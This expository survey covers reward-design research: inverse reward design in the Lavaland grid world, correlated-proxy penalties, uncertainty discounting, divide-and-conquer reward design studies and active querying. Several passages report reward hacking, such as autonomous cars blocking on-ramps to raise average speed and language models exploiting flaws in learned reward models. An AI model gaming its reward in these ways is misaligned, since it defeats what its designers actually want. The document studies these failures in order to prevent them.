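Adding the same amount of each feature to every trajectory doesn't change the inference or the choice of a robot that maximises expected reward, but it can reverse a cautious robot's choice.

Using route C as the zero point in the example means subtracting its features from those of both routes. C is then worth 0 under every reward. D has 4 more dirt cells and 1 fewer lava cell than C, so it is worth +4 under w₂ but −4 under w₁ and w₃.

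| Zero point | Worst case for C | Worst case for D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cells crossed | −9 | −5 | D |
| Route D | −4 | 0 | D |
| Route C | 0 | −4 | C |

The routes and the posterior are the same in each row, but in the last row the cautious robot drives across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the general pattern for two options. If all of one option's features are zero, the robot picks that option unless the other is better under every reward in the posterior. This is undesirable because the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary.

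Their solution is to measure reward relative to something meaningful. They tried three reference points:

- **The initial state.** Its features become zero, so staying put has the same value under every reward. The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure.
- **The training features.** The zero point is what the robot would have collected on average by following the written reward in the training environment. When unsure, the robot tries to reproduce that behaviour.
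- **The other trajectories.** For each reward, the robot subtracts the logarithm of the maximum-entropy normalising constant. A route then scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every reward.

On the test map, using the training features leads the robot to D. The training route crossed 6 dirt cells and was worth −6 under all three rewards, so measured against it, C has a worst case of −3 and D has a worst case of +1. Comparing with the other trajectories produces an exact tie, with a worst case of about −4.02 for each route, because C is 4 points better than D under w₁ and 4 points worse under w₂. This method treats a needless detour as just as bad as a trip across lava that loses the same number of points.

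The training features worked best in the preliminary comparison. The team attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route much like one from training. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

### Four versions of Lavaland

For the main experiments, the team turned the story of Alice and Rob into Lavaland, a grid world with four terrains: target, grass, dirt and lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, with dirt and grass in the same ratio as before (66.5 and 28.5 percent). The map generator favoured layouts in which neighbouring cells have the same terrain.

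In the side-effect version, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. The training map has no lava, so the lava weight in the written reward is not evidence of what the designer wants.

In the reward-hacking version, the robot has two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agree in training, but on the test map one classifies lava as grass and the other classifies it as the target. A robot that takes the written reward literally may head for the lava if that reward uses the second sensor. A robot that uses inverse reward design takes into account that the designer could equally well have used the first. In the worst case lava is worth only as much as grass, so the robot goes to a cell that both sensors classify as the target.

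Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered both versions unrealistic, because a designer who forgot about lava would hardly have built a lava detector. In the other two versions the robot never observes the terrain type. It receives 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread depend on the terrain. The designer wants to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and there are two ways to do it:

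- **Raw observations.** The designer takes 1,000 examples of the three known terrains and fits a linear formula that predicts the reward from the 50 numbers.
- **Classifier features.** The designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attaches the rewards to the labels.

The team recorded the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. They compared a literal robot with cautious robots that used inverse reward design, with either the sampled proxies or the maximum-entropy approximation. The cautious robots did substantially better. They avoided the lava reliably in the two versions with terrain features, and the results with raw observations were essentially the same. The team published these results as bar charts without giving the percentages.

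The success with raw observations is more interesting because the robot had no concept of lava. It could still detect that many weightings of the 50 numbers fitted the training behaviour equally well but disagreed about these new cells.

Every robot did much worse with classifier features. The classifier has to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and a single cell labelled as the target can attract a robot that takes the reward literally. If each lava cell had a one in three chance of being labelled as the target, a map with five lava cells would contain at least one false target 87 percent of the time.

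Inverse reward design is also harder here. The training behaviour comes from planning with the labels, which are a non-linear function of the 50 numbers, but the robot looks for a reward that is linear in those numbers. It has to find weights that reproduce the behaviour, as well as work out how uncertain they are. With raw observations the written reward is already linear, so finding matching weights is easy.

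### What the experiments leave open

The robot avoids anything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the example with routes C and D, if w₄ were the true reward, C would be worth +7, and the cautious robot would give up 12 points by taking D. They expected the solution to depend mainly on asking the designer, an approach that later work took up.

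This drawback doesn't show up in the experiments' measure, which is the share of runs in which the robot touches lava. That measure shows whether the robot was careful, but not whether it was useful. A robot that never moves touches no lava, and neither does one that makes an enormous detour.

The team also chose their planning rule by trying the options on the side-effect and reward-hacking features, so the results for those two versions may be somewhat inflated. The written rewards in these versions were random rather than designed by people. The worlds were small enough to solve exactly, and the rewards were linear. The model of the designer assumed independent mistakes, but real designers may make the same mistake systematically.

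### Training against every plausible reward

Inverse reward design needs a model of the training environment and a way to plan in it for many different rewards. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a similar idea about designers, but their approach requires less. They argue that a designer usually imagines a range of behaviour and writes a reward that works for it. They represent this range by a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

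One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times, because when people drive normally, higher speeds mean shorter journeys. But autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

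Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true reward a new policy gains over the base policy. If r is the correlation and g is the gain in proxy reward, with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. To calculate it, one divides how often the new policy visits each combination of state and action by how often the base policy does, averages this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtracts one. With r = 0.6 and g = 1, a χ² of 1.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.18. With a χ² of 4, the lower bound is −1, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy.

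Their algorithm therefore maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty based on χ². The usual penalty in RLHF compares how likely each policy is to choose each action, but it can stay small even when the outcome changes greatly. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty also depends on the states a policy reaches, so it is large in such cases.

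The table gives the median true reward in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
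| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in every environment, but in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political downside of restrictions, the penalty recovered little of the possible gain. These results are for the best penalty strength, which the team picked by looking at the true reward, so a designer without the true reward could not pick it the same way.

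In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply worst-case planning to this setting. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of all rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. This worst reward has an exact formula, so they don't need to sample. The correlation places no limit on the true reward in places the base policy never goes, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. This gives the policy a strong incentive to avoid anything new, as the robot in Lavaland did.

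On the same scale as before, their guarantee is:

true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

With r = 0.6 and g = 1, this gives 0.20 at a χ² of 1.25 and −0.79 at a χ² of 4, so it is somewhat tighter than the earlier limit. But both limits reach zero at the same χ², about 1.56 in this example, so for a given policy and correlation they guarantee an improvement over the base policy in the same cases.

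Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with the χ² penalty in the same five environments. They measured the worst case in standard deviations from the base policy's average and left out anything the base policy never did.

| Environment | Worst case, χ² penalty | Worst case, max-min | True reward, χ² penalty | True reward, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −666 | −750 |
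| Pandemic policy | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Glucose control | −27.5 | −1.7 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| Tomato watering | −1.51 | −1.37 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | −1.84 | −0.10 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The max-min policies have a much better worst case in most environments. On the true reward, they do better in two environments and worse in three. Their worst case is negative in every environment, so none of them is guaranteed to match the base policy.

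A variant that considers only weighted sums of known features does better on this point. When the worst-case reward can use only the features in the proxy, the variant's worst case is +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic simulation. Assuming linearity helps least when the designer has left something out. If the worst-case reward can also use features that appear only in the true reward, such as commute time or political cost, the results fall to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic simulation.

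The method also depends heavily on the assumed correlation, which nobody knows in practice. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, in the traffic simulation. Only the policies trained with 0.3 and 0.4 earned more true reward than the base policy. They recommend starting with a moderate value, or estimating the correlation from a sample of situations where someone has supplied the true reward.

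### Discounting uncertain rewards

Some methods keep a single estimate of the reward and reduce it wherever it seems unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of each action by a number that grows with uncertainty:

score = μ / (1 + λ(α σₘ + β σₕ))

Here μ is the average estimate from five separately initialised learners, σₘ is how much their estimates differ, and σₕ is how much three simulated human annotators disagree. The other letters are fixed settings, and β here is unrelated to the designer's reliability.

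Singha tested this in a 10 × 10 grid with a goal worth 10 points and three traps that give 4 points but are bad under the true reward. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard deep Q-learning agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average and the discounting agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6 percent. Three conservative learning methods did no better than the standard agent.

This result needs some caution because one of the simulated annotators is five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so the annotators' disagreement practically marks where the traps are. In a more informative test on a smaller grid, the discounting agent made about 4 trap visits when it used only the learners' disagreement, compared with 16.2 for ordinary Q-learning and about zero for the full method. Measuring the disagreement without discounting for it hardly helped.

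Some of the reported figures also don't fit together. Singha gives 274 trap visits in one comparison and 10 in another, for the same method, grid size and number of episodes. The stated gap between observed and true return is 3.2, but the returns are 9.1 and −4.0, which differ by 13.1. The discounting agent also earned only 1.23 points per episode in the 10 × 10 grid, whereas walking straight to the goal would earn about 8. It probably seldom reached the goal, which a count of trap visits would not show.

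Dividing by uncertainty also brings back the zero-point problem, because it lowers a positive estimate but raises a negative one toward zero. With Singha's settings, and the spread of the posterior as the only uncertainty, route C's score would improve from −4.82 to about −0.96, while D's would stay at −5. The robot would drive across the lava because it was unsure about the lava. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive estimates.

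Subtracting a penalty avoids this. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use a penalty for a language model that writes many answers and submits the one that a learned reward model scores highest. The more answers the model writes, the more likely it is that one gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If the network predicts badly, the answer is unusual, and they lower its score accordingly.

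With 512 answers per problem, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 81.1 percent with the penalty and 71.5 percent without it. On a harder and quite different set of reasoning tasks, accuracy was 11.0 percent with the penalty and 1.7 percent without it. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer did better on those tasks, at 22.1 percent. The penalty measures only how unusual an answer is, so it would also penalize an unusually good one.

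Caution early in training does not always carry over to later stages. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models that first learn from fixed data and then train further against a learned reward. In the experiments, stronger conservatism in the first stage, which keeps a model closer to a reference model, increased reward hacking, although developers generally assume that it makes later training safer. The hacking arose when the models produced outputs unlike those the reward model had learned from.

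## One reward for each environment: user studies with grid worlds and a robot arm

The cautious planners start from a reward that somebody has already written, but writing one is hard. A designer usually picks several training environments and looks for one set of weights that gives good behaviour in all of them. A change that corrects the robot in one environment often breaks it in another, so the designer has to revise the weights again. Ellis Ratner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan suggest in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* that the designer instead write a separate reward for each environment and let the robot infer one common reward from all of them.

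The separate rewards can have conflicting weights, because Ratner and colleagues assume only that each one tends to produce behaviour that scores highly under the true reward in its own environment.

### Multiplying the evidence

With N environments, the robot multiplies the likelihoods of the N written rewards:

P(w | w̃₁ … w̃_N, M̃₁ … M̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N)

Each factor is the designer model from inverse reward design, applied to one environment.

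Suppose the delivery robot's owner writes a reward for each of two maps. Both maps have a route of 6 dirt cells. The other route has 2 dirt cells and 2 grass cells on the lawn map, and 2 dirt cells and 1 lava cell on the lava map. Dirt has a weight of −1. The robot considers two grass weights and two lava weights, so there are four possible rewards, all equally likely at first. The owner can write any of them.

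The owner really wants −3 for grass and −8 for lava. For the lawn map they write −3 for grass and leave lava at 0, since there isn't any. For the lava map they write −8 for lava and leave grass at −0.5. Both rewards keep the robot on the dirt. With β = 1, the posterior is:

| Grass | Lava | After the lawn map only | After the lava map only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −8 | 0.474 | 0.491 | 0.932 |
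| −3 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| −0.5 | −8 | 0.026 | 0.491 | 0.050 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

The lawn map makes a mild dislike of grass unlikely but leaves the two lava weights equally likely. The lava map makes one of the lava weights unlikely but leaves the grass weights equally likely. Combining the two maps gives a 93 percent probability to a reward that the owner never wrote down.

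On a third map that offers all three routes, a robot following the lawn-map reward would cross the lava, and one following the lava-map reward would cross the grass. Averaging the written weights gives −1.75 for grass and −4 for lava, and the grass route then scores highest by half a point. The posterior mean has weights of about −2.87 for grass and −7.86 for lava, which keep the robot on the dirt. Averaging fails because it counts the weights that the owner left alone as if the owner had meant them.

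Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the written rewards are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know the true reward and the environment, knowing the other written rewards doesn't help us predict what the designer will write. A designer who starts each environment from the last one's settings may break this assumption. If they carry the same misconception through five environments, the robot counts it as five independent pieces of evidence.

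The multiplication can also go wrong when the rewards conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, point out that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, every candidate may have a very low likelihood for at least one of the sources. Rescaling the tiny products to add up to one can then produce nonsense. Suppose the owner writes two rewards for the lawn map, one that sends the robot round the grass and one that sends it across. One of these must be a mistake. The mistake loses 2 points if the grass weight is −3, and 3 points under the other candidate weight. At β = 5, which assumes that designers are careful, this one-point difference is still enough to make the robot more than 99 percent sure that the weight is −3.

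### Computing the posterior

Ratner and colleagues estimate the normalising constant of each likelihood by Monte Carlo integration, which means averaging over random samples. They draw K sets of weights, each between 0 and 1, and find the best trajectory ξₖ for each set in the environment. Then:

Ẑ(w) = (1/K) × Σₖ exp(β × reward of ξₖ under w)

This is close to the sampled approximation in the original method, though it has no extra term for w itself.

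The robot samples from the posterior with the Metropolis algorithm. It starts from a set of weights, proposes a random change, and compares the prior times the likelihoods at the old and new weights. If the new value is higher, the robot accepts the change. If it is a fifth as high, the robot accepts with a probability of one fifth. In the example, it would accept a move from the most likely reward to the one with harmless lava about 2 percent of the time, and would always accept the move back. Over many steps, the robot visits each region of weights in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

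Finally, the robot plans with the mean of these samples.

### Sliders, terrains and a robot arm

Ratner and colleagues first tested the method with 30 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The robot navigated a grid world with five terrains and could also move diagonally. Participants set the weights with sliders and compared the robot's path with a target path on the screen. Each person worked on the same five maps, none of which contained all five terrains, under two conditions. In the independent condition, they saw one map at a time and wrote a reward for each. In the joint condition, they saw all five at once and wrote a single reward.

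The target paths came from a hidden true reward, so the team could measure regret, which is how much less true reward a robot earns than it would with the best possible behaviour. They measured it on 100 randomly generated maps that participants had not seen. Independent design took significantly less time than joint design (p = 0.04) and led to significantly lower regret (p < 0.01). Participants rated independent design 5.49 on average and joint design 2.35, on a seven-point scale built from six questions about speed, ease and frustration.

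The other main study used a simulation of the Jaco, a robot arm with seven joints, in a room with a table, a vase and a person. The reward's four features were based on the distances from the arm's hand to the person's head and torso, the vase and the table. Sixty people adjusted the four weights until the arm's movement came close to one they had been shown. As in the grid worlds, designing one reward for each environment took less time (p < 0.01) and led to lower regret and higher ratings (both p < 0.0001).

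Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4 percent less time, raised the ease-of-use rating by 84.6 percent and reduced regret by 69.8 percent. The rating rose by 134 percent in the grid worlds, so it must have risen much less for the robot arm.

### Easier design or better inference?

In the independent condition, people solve smaller problems, and the robot treats their rewards as evidence instead of following them literally. To separate these two differences, Ratner and colleagues added a control called augmented joint design. They took each participant's joint reward, treated it as if the person had written it separately for every training map, and ran the same inference. The robot then planned with the mean of the resulting posterior.

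In the grid worlds, inference reduced the regret of the joint rewards, so it accounts for part of the gain, though the team shows how much only in a bar chart. Independent design still had significantly lower regret than joint design with inference, both in the grid worlds (p < 0.001) and with the robot arm (p < 0.0001). The 69.8 percent reduction is measured against the ordinary joint process, so it includes whatever the inference contributed.

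Only the behaviour that a reward leads to counts as evidence, so a joint reward that produced the right path on all five maps would give the robot exactly the same posterior as five separate rewards that did so. In the two-map example, an owner who wrote −3 and −8 for both maps would also leave the robot 93 percent sure. Apart from sampling noise, the remaining gap must therefore come from the paths, and people seem to have matched the right paths less well when one reward had to work on every map.

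### When the advantage disappears

Ratner and colleagues ran three more grid-world studies, each with 80 new participants, to find out when dividing the problem helps. On average, independent design took 25.7 percent less time and led to 43.6 percent less regret. Both gains were smaller than in the main studies.

One study varied the feasible set, which is the set of all rewards that produce the desired path on a given map. Any grass weight below −2 works on the lawn map, whatever the lava weight, and any lava weight below −4 works on the lava map, whatever the grass weight. A person designing separately can choose any reward in the current map's feasible set, while a person designing jointly has to find a reward that is in every map's set.

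As the team expected, people designing separately finished a map faster when its feasible set was larger (p < 0.0001). Evidence that a larger overlap saved time in joint design was only weak (p = 0.11). Maps with small feasible sets were harder but led to lower regret, because few wrong rewards fit them. For example, if a map accepts only grass weights between −3 and −2, it is harder to find one with the slider, but solving the map narrows the weight to that range. On maps with small feasible sets, the regret advantage of independent design shrank and was no longer significant. The team used one set of five maps for each combination of sizes, so some of these differences could be due to the particular maps.

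*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) presents a method for non-experts built around a feasible region. Once the terms of a linear reward are chosen, the method tracks this region, which contains all the weights consistent with a person's stated preferences. The person answers further questions to narrow the region and never has to find working weights by moving sliders.

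Another study varied how many of the five terrains appeared on each map. Independent design did better with three or four terrains per map, but the two processes did about the same with two or five. With all five terrains on every map, a designer has to balance every weight each time, just as in joint design. With only two, the trade-offs are so simple that joint design is easy as well. The evidence was clearest in the ease-of-use ratings, while the differences in time and regret were not statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

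The arm study does not fit this explanation neatly. Every room contained a table, a vase and a person, so all four features were always present, yet independent design had a clear advantage. Perhaps an object far from the arm's path hardly affects the movement, so only a few weights matter in any one room.

The last study compared sets of three, five, seven and nine maps. Independent design had lower regret and better ratings overall, but it saved significant time only with five maps, the number used in the main study. Hadfield-Menell explains in his thesis that three maps are few enough to handle together, while writing a separate reward for each of many maps takes a lot of work. The team's claim in the conference abstract that independent design "compares favorably" with joint design fairly describes these results.

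### Matching a path and knowing what you want

In all these studies, participants reproduced behaviour that the experimenters showed them. This let the experimenters calculate regret and kept differences of opinion about the task from affecting the results. But it also removed a large part of a designer's job, which is deciding what the robot should do. The target path was already a demonstration, so a robot could have learned from it directly by inverse reinforcement learning. The studies therefore show that people can turn a known path into weights more easily one map at a time, but not whether people's own wishes would stay consistent across maps.

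In the grid worlds, participants also always did the independent condition first. Ratner and colleagues thought this might have put independent design at a slight disadvantage, since people had more practice by the time they reached joint design. Tiredness could have had the opposite effect and might explain some of the low ratings for joint design. The arm study is more convincing on this point because the team varied the order, after seeing strong learning effects in a pilot.

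The robot uses the mean reward, which limits what we can conclude about safety from the regret figures. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and mention risk-averse planning as an alternative. Their test maps rearranged a fixed set of five terrains, so the figures don't show how the robot would treat an unfamiliar one.

A designer may also have far more environments available than anyone could write rewards for, and Ratner and colleagues left open how to choose among them. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the robot choose. It looks for the environment where the designer's next reward should reduce its uncertainty the most:

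expected gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the next reward

They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit for two equally likely possibilities. After the lawn map in the example, the robot has one bit of uncertainty about lava and 0.29 bits about grass. A reward for the lava map would remove about 0.87 bits on average, while another reward for the lawn map could remove at most 0.29, so the robot would ask about the lava map.

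He and Dragan tested this with a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. With simulated designers, choosing environments this way led to lower regret than choosing them at random or picking the most crowded roads. This held whether the designer wrote a new reward for each environment or revised one reward for all of them. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other cars where the current reward made the robot's car crash.

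He and Dragan also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for the driving they personally preferred. There was no true reward to compare against, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the road, and their method led to the fewest. Some of the behaviour the experts rated worst, including near misses, broke none of the rules. This study comes closer to real design work, but it compared ways of choosing environments, so we cannot tell from it whether separate rewards are still easier to write when people have to decide for themselves what they want.

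The robot can propose only environments that its simulator or dataset contains, so a robot whose simulator has no lava will never propose an environment with lava. He and Dragan caution that the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated if it is deployed in a drastically different environment.

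## Choosing among candidate rewards: the flight-shopping assistant

Asking for a reward in a new environment is one way to fill the gaps a finished reward leaves. Sören Mindermann, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Dylan Hadfield-Menell propose another in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. Their robot stays in one training environment and asks the designer to pick the best reward from a small set, called a query. It then updates its posterior and chooses the next query. The designer often has to choose between rewards that all lead to poor behaviour, and these choices can reveal preferences that the finished reward leaves open.

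### The overnight flight

The paper's example is a program that buys plane tickets. Alice wants a cheap flight, but she would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. Her training environment is a short list of flights. The stops and flight times below are one way to fill in the example.

| Flight | Stops | Overnight | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | −6 − 5 − 3 = −14 |
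| $7 | 0 | yes | −7 − 3 = −10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | −8 − 5 = −13 |

Alice first writes a reward with a weight of −1 on price, and the program picks the $6 flight. She notices the layover and adds a weight of −5 on stops. The program now picks the $7 flight, which is the best one for her, and she thinks the job is done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one. Later the program has to choose between two nonstop flights, an overnight one for $6 and a daytime one for $8. It buys the overnight one, although Alice would rather have paid $2 more for the daytime one.

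Inverse reward design alone does not prevent this. The $7 flight is the best on the training list for any overnight penalty below $6, so the finished reward is very weak evidence of whether the penalty is $0 or $3. Suppose the robot considers these two penalties equally likely, already knows the other weights, and assumes a β of 1. Suppose also that Alice could have written the finished reward, one that penalises only price, or one that penalises only overnight flights. After she writes the finished reward, the probability of the $3 penalty falls from 50 to 49 percent.

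Now the robot offers Alice only the other two rewards. The price-only reward picks the $6 flight, and the overnight-only reward picks the $8 flight, the only daytime flight on the list. Alice wants neither, but with a $3 penalty for flying overnight, the $8 flight is better for her by 1 point, so she chooses the overnight-only reward 73 percent of the time. If she didn't mind flying overnight, the $6 flight would be better by 2 points, and she would choose the overnight-only reward 12 percent of the time. When she chooses it, the probability of the $3 penalty rises to 85 percent.

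The average penalty under the posterior rises from $1.47 to $2.56. The new average is more than the $2 price difference between the two later flights, so a program that plans with the posterior mean now buys the daytime one.

### How much the answers can reveal

Mindermann and colleagues explain the advantage with a counting argument. If a perfectly rational designer picks one of N proxy rewards, the choice reveals only which proxy is best, so it has at most N possible outcomes. If the robot can ask the designer to compare any two proxies, it can eventually learn how the designer ranks all of them, and there are up to N! (N factorial) possible rankings.

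With Alice's three rewards, picking one has 3 possible outcomes and ranking them all has 6. With ten rewards, the numbers are 10 and 3,628,800. A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, so it would take at least 22 such choices to single out one of the 3,628,800 rankings.

Both numbers are upper limits, because several proxies may lead to the same flight and comparing those proxies reveals nothing. The ranking also covers only behaviour that is possible in the training environment. If every flight on the list left in the morning, Alice's ranking would reveal nothing about her view of overnight flights. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training, such as lava in the original experiments.

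### Picking the most informative query

The robot chooses the query with the largest expected information gain:

expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, and the average is over the robot's current posterior. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about which reward Alice will choose. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew her true reward. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that comes only from Alice's mistakes.

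If the two penalties are equally likely beforehand and Alice chooses between the price-only and overnight-only rewards, the first term is 0.98 bits and the second is 0.68 bits, so the expected gain is 0.30 bits. If she chooses freely among all three rewards, the terms are 0.29 and 0.28 bits, and the gain is about 0.02 bits. This gain is small because the robot can predict that Alice will write the finished reward whatever she thinks of overnight flights.

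The second term also rules out pointless questions. If two rewards both lead to the $7 flight, Alice can only choose between them at random. The robot is completely unsure of her answer, so the first term is one bit. The second term is also one bit, so the gain is zero.

Some other ways of choosing questions lack this protection. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Erdem Bıyık and colleagues criticise volume removal, a rule that tries to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible, because showing a person the same behaviour twice can count as an ideal question under it. In a follow-up with simulated and real users, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), they found that information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Their users compared behaviours instead of rewards, but the formula is the same.

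However, information gain doesn't always help. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), it reduced the number of questions when the reward had few dimensions. This advantage disappeared as dimensions were added, and with the most dimensions tested, information gain needed more questions than random selection.

### Small sets and sliders

Even with this formula, the robot can't check every possible query, because a pool of 100 rewards contains about 75 million different sets of five. Mindermann and colleagues have the robot build a query greedily. It starts with one reward chosen at random, calculates the gain from adding each of the others, adds the best one, and repeats until the query is large enough. For a set of five, this takes about 400 calculations.

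Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a small pool can still cover most of the possible behaviours to ask about. The robot plans once for each reward in the pool before the questions begin. After that, it needs no more planning to select discrete queries or learn from the answers. It can infer the true reward even if that reward isn't in the pool.

Small queries also make the normalising constant easier to compute. It is a sum with one term for each reward in the query, instead of one for every proxy the designer could have written, so a choice between two rewards needs only two terms. The query also lists exactly which options Alice had, so the robot doesn't have to infer them.

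Whole rewards can be hard to compare if they differ in many weights. Mindermann and colleagues therefore designed a second type of question, the feature query, in which Alice sets one or a few weights while the robot holds the rest fixed. She could do this with a slider and watch how the behaviour changes.

The weights the robot fixes affect what it can learn from Alice's slider setting. If it fixes price at −1 and stops at 0, the program switches from the $6 flight to the $8 flight when the overnight penalty passes $2. Alice prefers the $8 flight, so she moves the slider past that point, and the robot learns that her penalty is probably more than $2. If the robot fixes stops at −5, the program picks the $7 flight at any penalty below $6. Alice is happy with that flight, so she has no reason to move the slider from zero.

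The robot greedily chooses which weights to free, and adjusts the fixed weights to make the question more informative. To calculate the expected gain, it considers only a few slider positions, such as nine for a single free weight, though Alice can use a finer scale. Optimising the fixed weights requires planning for each new question, but this took at most a few seconds on one graphics processor.

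Mindermann and colleagues argue for asking Alice about rewards rather than just showing her two flights, even though she can answer by looking at flights. There are usually far fewer rewards than trajectories to search through, they say, and a slider lets the robot ask about hundreds of rewards at once. Each trajectory Alice sees is also the best one for some reward, which should make it easier to understand than a random one.

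### Experiments with simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method in two simple domains. One was a list of 100 flights, each with 20 randomly generated features. The other was a 10 × 10 grid with random walls and 20 objects, where the robot should stay close to "hot" objects and away from "cold" ones. The robot asked 20 queries in one training environment. After each answer, the team measured the regret of a robot that planned with the posterior mean in 100 new environments. In most experiments, the robot considered a million possible true rewards.

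To isolate the effect of query size, they first used random queries and limited the possible rewards to 10,000 so that the full method was feasible. The first query was more informative when the set was larger, and most informative with the full method, which offers every proxy. But repeating the full method mostly confirmed which behaviour was best in training. Smaller queries led to lower regret after as few as five questions, because they also revealed how the designer ranked worse options.

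With a million possible rewards and five rewards per query, choosing queries by information gain did much better than choosing them at random. The difference grew over time, since a random query is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains. The greedy search did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random queries. For feature queries, choosing the free weight carefully helped, and optimising the fixed weights helped further, though the robot got good results without optimising them.

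The robot could also infer a non-linear reward from questions about linear ones. Alice might dislike a layover much more on an overnight flight, which no weighted sum of the two separate features can express. But her choices between flights can reveal it, because the robot learns from the behaviour each reward produces, not from the weights. The team gave the simulated designers rewards with hundreds of such interaction terms and found that feature queries still worked well. When the robot wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but still had high regret in new environments.

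In all these experiments, the designer was a program that chose according to the same formula the robot used to interpret its answers, with the same β of 0.5, so the results can't show what happens when that formula misdescribes a person. The team also assumed that larger queries don't make people less accurate, an assumption they call unrealistic. It favours large queries, so real people might benefit even more from small ones. But small queries often involve bad options, which people might find hard to compare.

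### Can people answer?

The closest tests with real people cover two parts of the task, choosing between written rewards and setting weights. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a small game, aiming to match the preferences of an expert who had ranked 12 example runs. From the rewards alone, participants picked the one that trained the better agent 65 percent of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. One complained that it was hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen."

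Success rose to 93 percent when participants also saw an alignment score for each reward. This score compares the reward's ranking of pairs of example runs with the expert's. If there are no ties, it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. For example, five agreements and one disagreement give 0.67. In Mindermann and colleagues' version, Alice would see the behaviour each reward produces, so her task should be easier than judging rewards by their weights. Still, the study suggests that a robot should always show the behaviour when it asks such a question.

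Setting weights also takes a lot of work. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had another 11 practitioners tune eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. They changed the weights about 50 times on average without the alignment score and 44 times with it. Agents trained on rewards tuned without the score touched down on the pad in 20 percent of runs, compared with 63 percent for rewards tuned with it. A feature query should be easier because it leaves only a few weights to set, but neither study tested this.

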